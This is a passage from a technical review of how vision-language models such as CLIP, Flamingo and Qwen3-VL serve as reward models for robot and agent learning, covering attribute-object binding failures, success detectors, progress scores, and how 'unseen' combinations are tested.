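and three familiar objects determine the new one. Uselis and colleagues prove that, with such features and enough dimensions to keep the parts distinct, two partners per value are enough for a simple classifier to handle every new pair. In their networks, the additive structure became strong only above 75% coverage. High coverage was needed to produce the features, not to use them. Networks pretrained on large image collections had this structure in part, which gave them an advantage, but they too improved as coverage increased.

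Redhardt and colleagues studied more abstract tasks, each combining several modules from a fixed set. A network receives a description of the combination and must produce the right outputs. The number of training tasks needed for good generalization grew much more slowly than the number of possible tasks. They found the same pattern when networks had to learn the best behaviour in a grid world for different combinations of rewards. Those rewards were given, not learned, so this too is evidence about behaviour.

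Much of the disagreement comes from different uses of the words "data" and "coverage". Uselis and colleagues increased the number of images of the same pairs, whereas Redhardt and colleagues increased the number of different tasks. Both found that new combinations help. They still differ on the share of combinations that training must include, since Redhardt and colleagues withheld 99% or more of the tasks in some experiments. But a small share of a large set can contain a lot of variety. Choosing 6 modules out of 32 gives about 906,000 combinations. Training on one in a thousand still includes about 906 tasks, with each module appearing in about 170 of them. By contrast, in a table of three colours and three shapes, 67% coverage pairs each colour with only two shapes.

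The number of partners is therefore a better guide than the percentage, but it is incomplete because the partners also have to connect all the values. If red and blue appear only on balls and boxes, and green and yellow only on keys and cups, each value has two partners but no combination connects the two groups. Redhardt and colleagues state this as a condition for their tasks, requiring that no group of modules appear only in isolation from the rest.

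The form of the input also matters. With 6% coverage, SQOOP's learned tree reached 97.2% accuracy, while Uselis and colleagues' classifiers performed at chance. Part of the reason may be that SQOOP withholds statements rather than images. Its images contain random characters, so a network has probably seen an A next to a C many times before it has to judge a statement about them. Uselis and colleagues withheld the objects, and a network has to separate an object's colour from its shape before it can recombine them. Redhardt and colleagues' networks had an even easier task, because they received a description of the modules and unlimited fresh examples of each training task.

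The evidence on model size is also mixed. Redhardt and colleagues found that larger networks generalized better when they had enough data. *COGITAO* (2025), a study of visual reasoning, tested this claim with networks of 1, 5 and 25 million parameters and found no significant improvement on new combinations. However, it used 100,000 training examples at every size, so it did not test the effect of increasing data and model size together. In SQOOP with one partner, increasing the width of MAC's layers from 128 to 256 reduced the average error from 13.7% to 4.6%, but increasing it to 512 raised the error to 8.4%. These differences were about as large as the variation between runs, and Bahdanau and colleagues did not count them as a significant improvement.

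It is easier to give a reward model new pairings of instructions and images than new objects. An image of a red box can also serve as a failure example for other instructions, as in IMAGINE, but every such example still shows red on a box. If red has appeared only on boxes, a few images of red keys will probably help the model recognize a red ball more than many more images of red boxes.

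## Image-text similarity used as a reward

A designer can start from a model already trained on web data instead of collecting more images of red objects. OpenAI trained CLIP (2021) on 400 million captioned images. CLIP has one network for images and another for text, and each converts its input into a list of numbers called an *embedding*. Training moved the embeddings of an image and its caption closer together, and those of mismatched pairs further apart. The similarity between the embeddings of a camera image and an instruction can therefore serve as a reward without any training on the task.

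### From similarity to reward

Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, turned this idea into a method called VLM-RM. The basic reward is the cosine similarity of two embeddings:

R = (*g* · *s*) / (|*g*| |*s*|)

Here, *g* is the embedding of a description of the goal, such as "a humanoid robot kneeling", and *s* is the embedding of the current image. The reward is 1 if the two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

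Part of this similarity comes from things that never change, such as the presence of a robot. VLM-RM can therefore use a second sentence, the baseline, which describes the scene without the goal ("a humanoid robot"). With *b* as the baseline's embedding and all embeddings scaled to length 1, the reward becomes

R = 1 − ½ |α*p* + (1 − α)*s* − *g*|²

where *p* is the point closest to *s* on the line through *b* and *g*, and α sets the strength of the correction. At α = 0, this is the cosine similarity again. At α = 1, only the position along the line matters. Unless *p* lies beyond *g*, images then rank by the difference

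*g* · *s* − *b* · *s*

so the method in effect subtracts the baseline. Suppose a clear image of a standing robot has a similarity of 0.29 to the goal and 0.28 to the baseline, while a dark image of a kneeling robot has 0.27 and 0.23. The plain reward is higher for the standing robot, but the difference favours the kneeling one, 0.04 to 0.01. Rocamonde and colleagues found that most intermediate values of α worked better than 0 or 1.

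### What VLM-RM achieved

VLM-RM trained a simulated humanoid robot on eight postures, each described in one sentence. A rater watched 100 episodes per posture and counted an episode as a success if the robot held the posture at least half the time. The success rate was 100% for kneeling, sitting in the lotus position, standing up, raising the arms and doing the splits. It was 64% for hands on hips, and 0% for crossed arms and for standing on one leg. The robot's round feet may make it impossible to stand on one leg. Hands on hips and crossed arms look much like ordinary standing, and Rocamonde and colleagues suspect that CLIP could not detect the difference.

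The simulator's appearance also affected the results. For kneeling, the success rate was 36% in the original environment and 91% with more realistic textures. It reached 100% when the researchers also switched from a camera that followed the robot to a fixed one, because the moving camera made some postures impossible to judge.

All these figures measure policies. To measure the reward model itself, Rocamonde and colleagues compared its output with human labels, using a measure called the EPIC distance:

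distance = √((1 − ρ) / 2)

where ρ is the correlation between the reward and the labels. The distance is 0 for a perfect match and about 0.71 if the two are unrelated. For kneeling, it shrank steadily across four CLIP models of increasing size, but only the largest model produced a successful policy (100%, compared with 0% for the other three). A reward model can therefore improve considerably before the agent's behaviour shows it.

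### One object and several

The humanoid scenes contained a single figure, so they could not show whether CLIP links each property to the right object, which is called the *binding problem*. A scene with a red cube and a blue ball contains the same four concepts as a scene with a blue cube and a red ball. A model that only registers which concepts are present gives both scenes the same reward, whatever the instruction. For "find the red ball", a model that gives one point if anything is red and one if anything is a ball would give both scenes two points, although only the second contains a red ball.

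| Objects in view | Points for "red" | Points for "ball" | Total | Is there a red ball? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| red ball | 1 | 1 | 2 | yes |
| blue ball | 0 | 1 | 1 | no |
| red cube | 1 | 0 | 1 | no |
| red ball, blue cube | 1 | 1 | 2 | yes |
| blue ball, red cube | 1 | 1 | 2 | no |

A threshold between 1 and 2 always gives the right answer when only one object is in view, as in the earlier point system for colour and shape. With two objects, the same threshold wrongly accepts a blue ball next to a red cube as a "red ball", because the points for "red" do not depend on which object is red.

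The harm depends on how many objects the camera shows. Suppose the agent stops at a blue ball, and each other object in view is equally likely to be red, blue or green. The chance that at least one of them is red is 33% with one other object, 70% with three and 87% with five. A policy could learn to look for views that contain a ball of any color and any red object. A close-up egocentric view reduces the problem by leaving the other objects out. Subtracting a baseline does not help, because subtracting the score for "a ball" from the score for "a red ball" leaves mainly the contribution of "red", which the cube also supplies.

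Even if a model bound attributes to objects correctly, image-text similarity would not be an adequate reward for every instruction. For example, an image from a ceiling camera may match "a red ball" before the agent has moved.

### How CLIP performs with two objects

*Does CLIP Bind Concepts?* (Lewis, Nayak and colleagues, 2022) tested CLIP on rendered images of cubes, spheres and cylinders in eight colours. For each image, a model had to choose the correct label, such as "red cube", from five options. Of the 24 colour-shape pairs, 14 were available for training, 2 for validation and 8 for the final test. When an image showed two objects, two of the wrong options swapped their colours, so an image of a red cube and a yellow sphere had "red sphere" and "yellow cube" as wrong options.

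| Model | One object, test pairs | Two objects, training pairs | Two objects, test pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, unchanged | 92.4% | 27.0% | 31.4% |
| CLIP, fine-tuned | 78.5% | 86.9% | 0.25% |
| Sum of word vectors | 85.2% | 32.5% | 21.4% |
| Adjectives as matrices | 0.9% | 99.4% | 0.1% |

These scores measure how well the models match images with labels, which is what a similarity reward does, but no agent was trained on them. Random guessing would score 20%. A model that recognized every concept but no bindings would rule out the two unrelated options and guess among the other three, scoring 33%. Unchanged CLIP scored close to that, at 31.4%, and in 98% of its errors one of the two words was right. Its accuracy varied by pair and fell to 7% on the two validation pairs.

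Fine-tuning made CLIP much more accurate on the training pairs, but its accuracy on new pairs was much worse than chance. It had apparently learned to avoid labels that were never correct in training, as a reward model might if red balls appeared in its training data only as distractors. The last two rows show the same trade-off in simpler models. Adding a colour vector to a shape vector works for new single objects but cannot express binding. Treating each adjective as a matrix that transforms the noun's vector can express binding, but this model memorized the training pairs.

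With one object, 83% of unchanged CLIP's errors were in the colour alone. Each label has seven alternatives that differ only in colour and just two that differ only in shape, so this figure does not show that CLIP is worse at colours than at shapes. *Grad-ECLIP* (2025) examined which parts of an image influence CLIP's match with a word, and found that colour words picked out the right object better than words for other kinds of attribute.

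VLM-RM's gains from larger models may not extend to binding. *Probing Conceptual Understanding of Large Visual-Language Models* (2023) tested nine CLIP models. On its strictest score, all nine reached 57–59% when the alternatives differed in an object, but only 27–29% when they differed in how the elements were combined. *The Hard Positive Truth about Vision-Language Compositionality* (2024) also found no clear benefit from size in tests that swapped or replaced words. However, the nine CLIP models did not include the large model that VLM-RM needed for the kneeling task.

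### Missing information or a poor comparison

Low scores with two objects could mean that CLIP's embeddings contain no binding information, or that cosine similarity fails to use it. Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025) tested these possibilities separately in *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*. They consider it unfair to match a two-object image with a caption for one object, as Lewis and colleagues did, because CLIP learned to find the caption that best covers the whole image. They instead tested whether CLIP scored a full, correct caption higher than the same caption with the colours swapped. Its accuracy was only 50–58% on three sets of rendered images, where guessing gives 50%. The one-object test remains relevant to rewards, because an instruction such as "find the red ball" names only one of the objects in view.

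Koishigarina and colleagues then trained linear classifiers on the image embeddings alone, for example to name the colour of the cube. The classifiers were right in 95–99% of test cases. In a harder test, an image showed many green spheres and red cubes, and a linear classifier had to detect whether there was also one red sphere. Accuracy stayed above 80% with up to 35 objects, while CLIP's similarity scores did no better than chance. The embeddings therefore contain much of the binding information, but it is arranged differently in the image and text embeddings.

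A small correction recovered most of it. Koishigarina and colleagues multiplied each text embedding by a matrix **A** before the comparison:

score = *s* · **A***g*

They trained only this matrix, using captions with swapped attributes as hard negatives. Accuracy rose from 58% to 95% on images of coloured cubes, spheres and cylinders, but fell slightly on ordinary images of single objects. The test set held out whole scenes rather than colour-shape pairs. A red cube appeared in 16 of the 192 possible scenes, and only 19 scenes were in the test set, so the matrix had almost certainly been trained on red cubes. The 95% is therefore good evidence about binding attributes to objects, but not about generalization to unseen pairs.

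Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh (2026), in *How can embedding models bind concepts?*, did withhold pairs. They showed that CLIP's embedding of a scene is close to a sum of one part for each object, so replacing one object's part with another's gives nearly the embedding of the edited scene. They then trained small networks to predict a scene's embedding from a list of its colours and shapes, and tested them on scenes made entirely of held-out objects. The predictions usually contained the right colours and shapes, but for image embeddings they identified the right objects in at most 20% of cases. CLIP's part for a red ball is apparently hard to work out from its parts for other red things and other balls. A correction trained on familiar pairs may therefore fail on new ones, as fine-tuning did for Lewis and colleagues.

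This limitation is not inherent in comparing two embeddings. Uselis and colleagues trained CLIP-style networks from scratch on synthetic two-object scenes, and these learned to recognize held-out objects almost perfectly if training covered enough of the others. With 400 possible objects, the networks needed about 50% coverage, and with 2,500 or more, about 30%. Most of these networks read symbolic descriptions instead of images. The successful ones combined concepts by multiplication as well as addition. To see why this helps, give "red" and "ball" the value 1, and "blue" and "cube" the value −1. Adding the four values gives 0 for both of our scenes. Multiplying within each object first tells them apart:

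red ball and blue cube: 1 × 1 + (−1) × (−1) = 2

blue ball and red cube: (−1) × 1 + 1 × (−1) = −2

The values for "red" and "ball" can come from other objects, so the calculation also works for a red ball that never appeared in training.

In *Is CLIP ideal?*, Kang, Song and colleagues (2025) argue the opposite, that no system with one vector per image and cosine similarity can both represent an image's basic content and bind attributes to objects. They start from the requirement that an image of two objects should match the names of those objects better than the name of any other. They then place the image's embedding where its similarity is as high as possible to the two objects and as low as possible to everything else, which makes it a sum of the two objects' embeddings. But the original requirement was only a ranking, and the networks of Uselis and colleagues satisfy such a ranking while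 leaving room for the products. A reward also needs only to rank right states above wrong ones, so the argument does not rule out a similarity reward that binds correctly. Kang and colleagues instead keep the similarity between every patch of the image and every word, and use a small network to turn this grid into a score.

Newer models still have the problem. In *Diagnosing the Sources of Compositional Failure in Vision-Language Models* (2026), OpenCLIP and SigLIP 2 were 13–17 points less accurate when judging the elements of a description together than when judging them separately. A variant called CE-CLIP was 9–11 points more accurate on joint judgments, so the weakness does not affect every model of this kind.

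### Whether captions help with unusual pairs

Defenders of CLIP often argue that captions name colours and objects separately, which should help with unusual pairs such as a purple lemon. The evidence for single objects is encouraging. Unchanged CLIP scored 92% on the test pairs of Lewis and colleagues, and *Do Vision-Language Pretrained Models Learn Composable Primitive Concepts?* (2022) found that it recognized composite concepts at least as well as earlier methods did. In the same study, however, models built to derive the composites from CLIP's scores for the separate concepts did not link each composite to the right parts. CLIP may therefore recognize many combinations without composing them. Neither study isolates the effect of language, which would require a comparison with a model trained on the same images without captions.

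Language can also introduce a bias. *When are Lemons Purple?* (2022) tested CLIP with labels that included both colours and object names. CLIP was much less accurate when the correct label was the colour than when it was the object's name, which suggests that it uses colour mainly when no object name fits. A reward for "a purple lemon" could then depend largely on whether there is a lemon. Even if captions help CLIP recognize a single purple lemon, they do not solve the binding problem when a yellow lemon lies next to a purple cup.

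### Leaving position to a separate module

Relations between objects pose a similar problem, since "a yellow block on a red block" and "a red block on a yellow block" contain the same words. *Zero-Shot Reward Specification via Grounded Natural Language* (Mahmoudieh, Pathak and Darrell, 2022) found that plain CLIP similarity could reward an agent for balancing a pendulum, but not for moving a yellow object close to a blue one. The similarity rose as the objects approached each other, then dropped in the image where they were closest.

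Their Zero-Shot Reward Model (ZSRM) uses CLIP only to find the objects and leaves their arrangement to fixed rules. It works as follows:

1. For each object phrase, such as "yellow block", the method computes which parts of the image most increase CLIP's match with the phrase. The strongest point gives the object's coordinates.
2. Rules convert the coordinates into captions. For example, object 1 is "on top of" object 2 if |*x*₁ − *x*₂| < ε₁ and *y*₂ < *y*₁ < *y*₂ + ε₂.
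3. A second model, similar to CLIP, trains on these images and captions.
4. The agent receives a reward of 1 if its current image matches the goal sentence better than a set of wrong goal sentences, and 0 otherwise.

With ε₁ = 10 and ε₂ = 30, a yellow block at (100, 62) counts as on top of a red block at (102, 40), because the horizontal gap is only 2 and 62 lies between 40 and 70. The rule specifies which block is on top, which a list of concepts cannot do, but the user has to supply the object phrases in advance.

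On three tasks (pushing, stacking and placing), policies trained with this reward did as well as policies trained with the simulator's true reward. Mahmoudieh and colleagues then trained policies on 18 goals with red, green and yellow blocks, and trained a single policy to imitate them all. They tested it on 18 goals that involved a blue block, which had never appeared in its training images or instructions. The table gives the average number of time steps, out of a maximum of 100, that the blocks spent in the right arrangement.

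| What the policy received besides the image | Training goals | Goals with a blue block |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 17.9 | 14.8 |
| Number of the closest training goal | 26.7 | 17.2 |
| CLIP embedding of the instruction | 29.9 | 22.4 |

Giving the policy the CLIP embedding added 12.0 steps on training goals and 7.6 on the new ones, compared with giving it no instruction. These figures measure the policy's performance under the simulator's true reward, not how well ZSRM would have judged a blue block. "Blue" was also a new atom for the policy rather than a new combination of familiar ones. Because all the objects were blocks, CLIP could find each one by colour alone. Finding a red ball among red cubes and blue balls would again require binding colour to shape in the first step.

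### Why no pair is certain to be new

The blue block was new to the policy, but CLIP's training images surely included blue objects and probably blue blocks. CLIP was trained on 400 million images, so an attribute-object combination that appears in only one image in ten million would still appear about 40 times. At this scale, we can rarely be certain that a combination of common words is new to the model. OpenAI has not published the training images, so no one outside the company can check.

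The larger models in VLM-RM were trained on LAION-5B, a public collection whose captions researchers can search. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh found that most adjective-noun pairs never occur in the captions of the smaller LAION-400M, but the objects these pairs describe may still appear in its images. For example, a photograph captioned "our dog at the beach" may show a red ball that the caption doesn't mention, and another caption may call the ball "crimson". Searching the captions can therefore show that a phrase is rare, but researchers would have to search the images to show that the object is rare.

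It is more realistic to treat novelty as a matter of degree. If pretraining frequency predicts performance, as the title of *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks* (2025) states, a test of a reward model should report errors separately for common, rare and apparently absent pairs. A steep rise in errors as pairs become rarer would suggest that the model relies on having seen the combination.

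Rendered images can show attribute-object pairs that are rare in photographs. Koishigarina and colleagues created scenes with animals in eight colours, such as a red zebra next to a blue lion. The training data may still have included similar examples from toys and cartoons. An invented object with an invented name would be new, but its name would be an unknown word, so the test would no longer measure how the model combines known words.

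Researchers can be certain that a model has never seen a combination only if they control its training data. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025), in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, trained CLIP models on data in which they chose the kinds of image, or domains, and which objects appeared in each. The models needed a variety of domains in training to handle new combinations of object and domain. Yet a model that had seen some objects in a domain could do surprisingly badly on the others, sometimes worse than a model that had never seen the domain. However, people don't use these models as rewards. Researchers can certify only that a pair was absent from the fine-tuning data when a pretrained model has been fine-tuned on a known set of examples, and this includes generative models that answer whether a task has succeeded.

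## Fine-tuned success detectors and robot reward models

CLIP reduces the image and the instruction to one vector each before comparing them. A generative vision-language model processes images and text together and generates an answer, so a designer can ask it directly whether the agent carried out the instruction. In 2023, Du and colleagues turned this into a general method called SuccessVQA (VQA stands for visual question answering). The model receives a short video clip and a question such as "Did the agent successfully place the cactus left of the sofa?" and outputs "yes" or "no".

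### Turning a video into a verdict

Du and colleagues started from Flamingo, a pretrained vision-language model with 3 billion parameters. Human raters watched recordings of each task and marked the moment of success, if there was one. A program cut the recordings into clips of eight frames, sampled at one per second, and labeled a clip "yes" if it ended in a successful state. Fine-tuning changed only the layers that process the images and pass them to the language model, and left the language model itself unchanged.

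A recording usually contains several clips, so the method needs a rule for combining the answers. For instructions that specified a behaviour, a recording counted as a success if the model answered "yes" for any clip. This rule accumulates false positives, much as IMAGINE's OR over objects does. Recordings in the household domain described below averaged 2.6 clips, so a false positive rate of 5% per clip would become about 12% per recording if the errors were independent. For instructions that specified a final state, the model had to answer "no" for the first clip and "yes" for the last, so that an agent would get no credit for a drawer that was already open.

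### Three domains

The first domain was a simulated house in which people had given each other instructions such as "bring me the book from the living room". The training set contained about 547,000 recordings. A success detector that another team had designed specifically for this house was trained on the same data. The scores are balanced accuracies, which average the share of successes accepted and the share of failures rejected, so guessing gives 50%. They measure the success detectors and involve no policy training.

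| Household test | Purpose-built detector | Fine-tuned Flamingo |
|---|---|---|
| New recordings | 80.6% | 83.4% |
| Known tasks, new agents | 85.4% | 85.0% |
| New tasks, new agents | 49.9% | 59.3% |

Human raters would score about 88% because they sometimes disagree with each other. New agents alone did not lower scores, so the drop in the last row must come from the tasks. Those tasks used words that never occurred in training, such as "hit", "train engine" and "square" (as a shape in which to arrange objects). Flamingo's advantage probably came from pretraining data that contained these words, so the result is weak evidence about recombining familiar words.

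An accuracy of 59.3% is also too low for a reward. In the first section's example, 20 of 1,000 states were successes. A detector that was right on 59.3% of the successes and 59.3% of the failures would have a precision of about 3%, compared with 2% for rewarding states at random.

The second domain was a real robot arm that inserted or removed a small, medium or large gear. Raters labelled every recording for all six tasks, which is a good source of hard negatives because a video of the robot inserting the small gear also served as a failure for "insert the large gear". The two verbs and three sizes form a table like the one with the red ball, and one cell could have been held out, but training covered all six. The tests changed only the camera or added objects to the basket. The results table gives averages over the six tasks.

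| Gear test | Purpose-built detectors | Fine-tuned Flamingo |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar conditions | 98.3% | 89.7% |
| Camera on the other side | 65.7% | 83.8% |
| Extra objects in the basket | 87.6% | 88.8% |

The first row overstates the accuracy of both methods because most of its recordings came from the training set. Flamingo was less accurate on removal (82–87%) than on insertion (94–96%). Du and colleagues suspect this is because the data contained five times as many examples of insertion. They also used the detectors to select recordings for a policy to imitate. Policies trained on Flamingo's selection inserted the large gear in 30% of attempts, compared with 33% for those trained on the purpose-built detector's selection, so a four-point gap in detector accuracy on that task made little difference to behaviour.

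The third domain, Ego4D, consists of videos that people recorded with head-mounted cameras while cooking, cleaning or gardening. Flamingo reached 99% on its training clips and 62% on clips from new videos. Du and colleagues took the failure examples from frames just before the action in the same clip and asked the same question, so the question always named what the person was about to do. A model could therefore answer correctly by detecting whether anything had just changed, without identifying the object, and even a high score would not have shown that the model used the words in the question.

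### From yes or no to a progress score

Most robot reward models since then estimate progress rather than judge only success or failure. *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker et al., 2026) compared these approaches on three simulated tasks by fine-tuning a vision-language model to predict either success or progress, then training policies on its output. Policies learned nearly as well from predicted progress as from the simulator's true reward, and noticeably worse from predicted success. Whether the progress score was continuous or had five levels made no clear difference. Across versions of the reward model, lower error on held-out recordings was associated with better policies (a correlation of 0.83).

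A progress score gives partial credit for a near miss, which helps an agent that has not yet succeeded. But for instructions with several words, someone has to decide how much credit to give for acting on the wrong object. If lifting the red cup earns most of the credit for lifting the blue one, the agent has a reason to lift the red cup.

### One video, four instructions

Suppose a robot's camera records a red cup and a blue cup on a table, and the robot lifts the red one. The video is a success for "lift the red cup". We can turn the same video into a failure example by changing the instruction, and the instruction we choose determines what a reward model can learn from the example. The table shows the outputs of four possible models.

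| Instruction | Correct answer | Looks for the named object type | Ignores colour | Ignores the verb | Uses every word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| lift the red cup | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| close the drawer | no | no | no | no | no |
| lift the blue cup | no | **yes** | **yes** | no | no |
| push the red cup | no | **yes** | no | **yes** | no |

The errors are in bold. "Close the drawer" is a typical random mismatch. All four models answer it correctly because the picture contains no drawer, so training on such pairs does not favour any of these solutions over the others. "Lift the blue cup" penalizes the model that ignores colour, and "push the red cup" penalizes the one that ignores the verb, so neither can replace the other.

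To test whether a model solves the binding problem, both the blue cup and the other cup must be in the picture. If the blue cup is missing, the model can reject "lift the blue cup" because nothing is blue, without working out which cup moved.

Like the instructions that Zhou and Small generated, rewritten instructions have to appear among both the successes and the failures. A video of the blue cup being lifted can serve as a success for "lift the blue cup" and a failure for "lift the red cup". A held-out combination cannot appear among the successes without spoiling the test, so a designer who holds out "lift the blue cup" must keep it out of the rewritten failures too.

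Random mismatches rarely produce a near miss. Suppose a dataset has 59,000 different instructions and 50 of them differ from the right one only in colour. If every instruction is equally likely, about one random mismatch in 1,200 will test colour. A model that ignores the instruction fails on nearly all the mismatches, so training quickly pushes it to use the nouns, but the pressure to learn colour is about a thousand times weaker.

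### Rewound videos

*ReWiND* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) trained a reward model on only five demonstrations for each of 20 Meta-World tasks and about 356,000 recordings from Open X-Embodiment, which had roughly 59,000 different instructions (the figure used above). It passes the frames through a frozen image network and the instruction through a frozen text network, and trains a small Transformer to turn their outputs into a progress score between 0 and 1. It does not fine-tune a large vision-language model.

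All the recordings were successes, so Zhang and colleagues made failures in two ways. For a fifth of the training examples, they combined a video with a randomly chosen instruction and set the target to zero throughout. They also rewound most of the videos. A rewound video runs forward to frame *i* and then backwards for *k* frames, and the target follows it:

1/T, 2/T, …, *i*/T, (*i* − 1)/T, …, (*i* − *k*)/T

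where T is the length of the full video. If the full video has ten frames and the robot starts to go back after the sixth, the target rises to 0.6 and then falls to 0.5, 0.4 and so on. For the red cup, the result looks like a robot that grasps the cup and drops it.

Rewinding teaches a model that progress can be lost. It keeps the instruction and the objects the same, so the model learns nothing about colour, and all it learns about verbs is that lifting differs from lowering. The results from Zhang and colleagues are consistent with this. They measured how well the model's scores ranked failed, nearly successful and successful attempts at 17 unseen tasks. The rank correlation was 0.82 with rewinding and 0.56 without it, and the best earlier method reached 0.47. But every attempt was at the instructed task, so the test did not measure whether the model can recognise an attempt at the wrong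 one.

They also report a rank correlation of 0.79 between the score and elapsed time in successful videos of unseen tasks. This measures smoothness more than understanding, because a model that ignored the instruction and raised its score steadily from the first frame to the last would reach 1.

A third test did vary the instruction. Zhang and colleagues paired videos of the 17 unseen tasks with all 17 instructions, and the matching pairs generally received the highest scores. Some of the mismatched pairs are informative, such as a closing door with "close the window". However, because opening the door was a training task, the test did not include a closing door paired with "open the door", which would best show whether the model had learned the verb.

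### Rewritten instructions

Lee and colleagues rewrote instructions deliberately, using language models. They took successful recordings from Open X-Embodiment and produced failures in four steps:

1. GPT-5 mini described the scene and what the robot did.
2. It then planned new commands for which the same video would deserve a score of 1, 2, 3 or 4 out of 5.
3. A smaller language model wrote one command for each score.
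4. GPT-5 mini checked each result and discarded those that did not fit.

For a video of a robot putting a pepper into a pot, one new command was to put the pepper on the shelf, which counted as partial progress, and another was to clean the pot, which counted as none. Lee and colleagues also cut successful videos short to produce unfinished attempts at the original instruction. They added recordings from RoboArena, a collection of robot trials with natural failures that people had scored. They then fine-tuned two versions of Qwen3-VL, an open vision-language model, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, on the resulting 45,072 scored examples.

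Commands could refer only to visible objects, so the pipeline would write "lift the blue cup" only if a blue cup was in view, which is the more useful kind of negative. But it is unclear what score such a command would get, because the instructions to GPT-5 mini give the wrong object as an example of both no success (a score of 1) and, elsewhere, a missed central requirement (a score of 3). They also require it to reject a command whose main object doesn't match the one in the video. Some of the best colour negatives may therefore have received inconsistent scores or been filtered out. Lee and colleagues do not count how many commands changed only a colour or only a verb.

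The scoring rules also work better for some words than others. The planning step used only the final state, which suits instructions about where an object should end up. "Push the red cup" is harder to score this way because a cup can be pushed or carried to the same place.

Lee and colleagues measured the average distance between predicted and correct scores on the five-point scale, using a test set of 2,831 human-checked examples.

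| Model | Average error, all tests | Average error, RoboArena only |
|---|---|---|
| RoboReward, 8 billion parameters | 0.665 | 0.768 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.691 | 0.862 |
| GPT-5 | 0.811 | 1.028 |
| RoboReward, 4 billion parameters | 0.845 | 0.806 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (preview) | 0.851 | 1.234 |
| Qwen3-VL, 8 billion, before fine-tuning | 0.892 | 0.847 |

These are direct measurements of reward models as of the end of 2025. GPT-5 mini had an advantage because it helped create and filter the labels. An average over all kinds of error can also hide the kind that matters here. Suppose a model ignored colour but was otherwise perfect, and one test example in twenty showed an object of the wrong colour, for which the correct score was 1. The model would give those examples a 5, and its average error would be 0.05 × 4 = 0.2, far lower than that of any model in the table.

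The evidence that rewriting helps is similarly mixed. Training the smaller model without any of the artificial failures raised its error on the whole test set from 0.845 to 1.450. On RoboArena, where the failures are natural, the error hardly changed (0.806 when trained with the artificial failures and 0.797 without). Lee and colleagues argue that RoboArena is too narrow to show the benefit because it covers a single type of robot. But most of the other test examples were made by the same rewriting and cutting as the training examples. Also, without the artificial failures, every Open X-Embodiment video in training had the top score, so the model could learn to give that score to anything that looked like one of them. The comparison shows that a reward model needs failures from each source of data, but not how much of the gain came from attending to individual words.

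### Comparing two videos

Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) developed *Robometer*, the reward model that Luo and colleagues tested on drawers. Liang and colleagues collected over a million recordings from 21 types of robot and from people, including many failures without scores. It is hard to score the progress made in a failed attempt but easy to rank it below a success, so they trained the model, a 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL, on pairs of videos. For each pair, it predicts which video better fulfils the instruction, and it also predicts progress and success at every frame of the first video.

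There are three kinds of pairs. Some show a better and a worse attempt at the same instruction, and others show a video and a rewound version of it. The third kind, which Liang and colleagues call instruction negatives, combines videos of two different tasks with the instruction for one of them and sets the other video's progress to zero.

This last kind is meant to make the reward depend on the instruction, but it only requires the two instructions to differ. Most such pairs probably differ in the objects, the room and the robot, like the red cup and the drawer. Two videos of the same cabinet, one with the middle drawer opening and one with the upper drawer opening, would be far more instructive, but sampling from a million recordings will seldom pair them. This may help explain why Robometer hardly distinguished between drawers in Luo and colleagues' experiments. Nobody appears to have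 tested that explanation by retraining Robometer with more similar pairs.

On recordings from six new scenes at three institutions, Robometer's scores followed the order of progress 14% better on average than those of earlier models, and distinguished successful attempts from poorer ones 32% better in relative terms. Liang and colleagues also report that policies trained with Robometer succeeded 2.4 to 4.5 times as often as those trained with the best alternative in each application.

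### What "unseen" means

All these papers report results on something "unseen", but they use the word differently. Zhang and colleagues count a task as unseen if it needs new movements, looks different or has a new instruction, none of which requires a new combination of known words.

| Test | What was new | New combinations of known words | Measured on |
|---|---|---|---|
| SuccessVQA, household | words, agents | not separated | success detector |
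| SuccessVQA, gears | camera or extra objects | none | success detector |
| SuccessVQA, Ego4D | videos | not separated | success detector |
| ReWiND, simulation | 17 tasks | about 4 of the 17, not scored separately | reward model |
| ReWiND, real robot | clutter, positions or wording | none by design | policy |
| RoboReward, test set | task descriptions | not separated | reward model |
| RoboReward, real robot | two tasks in new settings | not separated | policy |
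| Robometer | scenes | not separated | reward model |

None of these tests has a split designed for recombination, but some of ReWiND's simulated tasks happen to pair known verbs and objects in new ways. Judging by the task names, closing a door, a window and a faucet are new pairings, because training included closing a drawer and opening the other three objects. Pushing a coffee mug is also a new pairing. The remaining tasks mostly add a wall, change a direction or introduce a new verb, such as "sweep".

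Even those four pairings may not have been new to the full model, since Open X-Embodiment includes robots that open and close doors. Zhang and colleagues also trained a version without that data. One of its two frozen networks had been trained only on images and the other only on text, so it could learn to connect words with videos only from the 20 training tasks. By contrast, nobody can rule out that the pretraining data for a model based on Flamingo or Qwen3-VL included the combination being tested. The version without Open X-Embodiment ranked attempts at the 17 tasks almost as well as the full model (0.76 compared with 0.82). That version would be a good starting point for a proper test, but its score is an average over all 17 tasks, so we can't tell from it how well the model did on the four new pairings.

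ReWiND's experiments with two real robot arms come even closer to testing recombination. The 20 published tasks combine a few colours with a few objects, including opening a red, a green and a blue bin and placing cups of different colours on a red plate. Zhang and colleagues trained the reward model on 15 tasks and kept five for evaluation. They do not name the five, but given the list, some are probably true recombinations. The reported score, a correlation of 0.91 with time in successful videos, cannot show whether the model distinguished the colours.

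RoboReward's test set has the strictest rule about language. No original task description appears in both training and test. This separates sentences, as in GridLU, but not attribute-object combinations, so "lift the red cup" could be in training and "pick up the red cup" in the test. The rule covers only the original descriptions, so a rewritten command in training may match a description in the test set. The model would then have been trained on that instruction only in examples of failure. All the robots and data sources in the test set also appear in training.

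*Large Reward Models* (2026) cites several more systems of this kind from 2025 and 2026, so a suitable test may already exist. Building one from existing data would not take much work. RoboReward's pipeline could withhold from training every command that combines "blue" with "cup", including the rewritten ones, and then test the model on videos of both cups under both instructions.

### When policies meet the false positives

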